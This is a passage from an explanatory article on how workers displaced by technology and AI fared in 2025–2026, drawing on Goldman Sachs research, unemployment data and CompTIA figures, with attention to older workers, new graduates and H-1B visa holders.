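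It is also too early to call the losses long-lasting. The latest survey took place in January 2026, at most about a year after workers lost their jobs in 2025, and often only a few months after. The claim about lasting harm is based on evidence from earlier technologies.

*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes that earlier research, which Goldman published in April. Mei and his colleague Jessica Rindels followed more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. They identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade, then tracked people who lost jobs in them.

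Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew almost 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Suppose three people each earn $100,000. If the one who keeps their job earns $120,000 after ten years, adjusted for inflation, someone who lost a job for other reasons would earn about $115,000, and someone displaced by technology about $110,000. On these figures, workers displaced by technology would have had about half of the long-term loss even if they had lost their jobs for other reasons.

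Goldman's explanation is that technology had also reduced the value of these workers' skills elsewhere, so they moved into more routine jobs. When they first returned to work, their real pay had fallen by over 3% more than that of people displaced from more stable occupations. A recession added about three weeks to the extra time they spent unemployed.

Workers who took vocational or technical courses within three years of losing their jobs saw their wages grow by about two percentage points more over the decade, and they were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Part of the difference may reflect who signs up, since people with more savings or motivation might have recovered faster anyway.

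The October estimates cover workers in exposed occupations, which are spread across many industries, so the estimates don't necessarily conflict with the high share of information workers who found jobs. In finance and insurance, for example, 27% of long-tenured displaced workers were unemployed in January 2026, which is much closer to what we would expect from Goldman's results.

### Why unemployment can be low when jobs are hard to find

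In August 2026, CBS News' *Job cuts plunge to a 2-year low despite AI fears, economic shocks* quoted an economist who said that recently laid-off workers were finding jobs as fast as the economy created them. But job growth averaged only 71,000 a month over the latest three months, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise*. The economist was also talking about workers in general, and technology workers may have done better or worse.

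National unemployment was 4.1% that month, according to PBS News' *Hiring burst of 162,000 jobs in August* (2026). The rate depends on how many people lose jobs and how long they take to find new ones, so it can stay the same while searches get longer. If 100 people become unemployed each week and each searches for 10 weeks, 1,000 people are unemployed at any time. The total is the same if 50 people become unemployed each week and each searches for 20 weeks.

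The United States had moved towards the second case. Fortune (2025) described a "low-hire, low-fire" job market that kept unemployment low but left unemployed people struggling to find work. Axios' *That 1969 jobless claims feeling* (2026) reports that only 187,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits in one week of July 2026, the fewest since 1969. New claims count people who have just lost jobs, so they don't measure how hard it is to find another. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected the low-hire, low-fire market to last another year.

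Measured unemployment is even lower among technology workers. CompTIA uses official data to calculate a rate for technology occupations across all industries. It was 3.6% in January, according to CompTIA's *Job postings for future hiring a positive*, and had fallen to 2.8% by July, according to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS. Employers were advertising about 603,000 technology jobs in July, compared with the nearly 380,000 that CompTIA counted in December 2025, though December is usually a quiet month for recruitment. In October, CompTIA (2026) reported that demand for technology staff had reached a three-year high.

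About 6.6 million people work in these occupations, so an unemployment rate of 2.8% means about 190,000 were unemployed. There were roughly three job advertisements for each of them, but an advertisement isn't always a separate vacancy, and people who already have jobs apply too. The advertised jobs also require a wide range of skills. About 46,000 of the advertisements were for software developers, and others were for systems engineers, support staff and data analysts.

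The unemployment rate can also fall because people leave the occupation. In July, technology employment dropped by about 26,000 while the unemployment rate fell from 2.9%. CBINEWS took this as a sign that displaced workers were finding new jobs quickly, but if those jobs were in technology, employment there shouldn't have fallen. The figures imply that the number of people working or looking for work in technology occupations shrank by about 34,000. Some of those who left may have taken other kinds of work, and others may have stopped looking. Sampling error could also account for much of a one-month change.

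The information sector had only 96,000 openings in July, so jobs there were scarcer than the national count of advertisements suggests. Fewer people in the sector were also resigning, which left fewer vacancies for laid-off workers to fill.

### Who has the hardest time?

Older workers are less likely to return to work after losing a job. Among long-tenured displaced workers in all industries, 73% of those aged 25 to 54 were employed in January 2026, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64 and 39% of those 65 and over. Retirement explains part of the gap. In the 2024 survey, 16% of the 55-to-64 group were unemployed, almost the same share as among younger workers, but far more had stopped looking for work. Some of them may have retired by choice, and others may have given up after a long search.

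Goldman found that even among people who returned to full-time work, those aged 35 and over from exposed occupations took about five weeks longer to do so than other displaced workers. Younger people from those occupations took about three weeks longer. In the bank's historical data, people who had spent less time in the job they lost also recovered better, probably because their skills were easier to use elsewhere.

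Many of the youngest workers struggle to get a first job. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman analysis in which unemployment among early-career technology workers had risen above the industry average. New graduates who have never worked don't appear in the displaced-worker survey or in unemployment rates by occupation, which classify people by their last job.

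Workers on temporary visas have less time to search. Many foreign engineers hold H-1B visas. Since January 2017, a federal rule has given H-1B holders up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Half of the unemployed information workers in August 2025 had been looking for at least 83 days. Published results from the official survey aren't broken down by visa status, so they don't show how many people had to leave.
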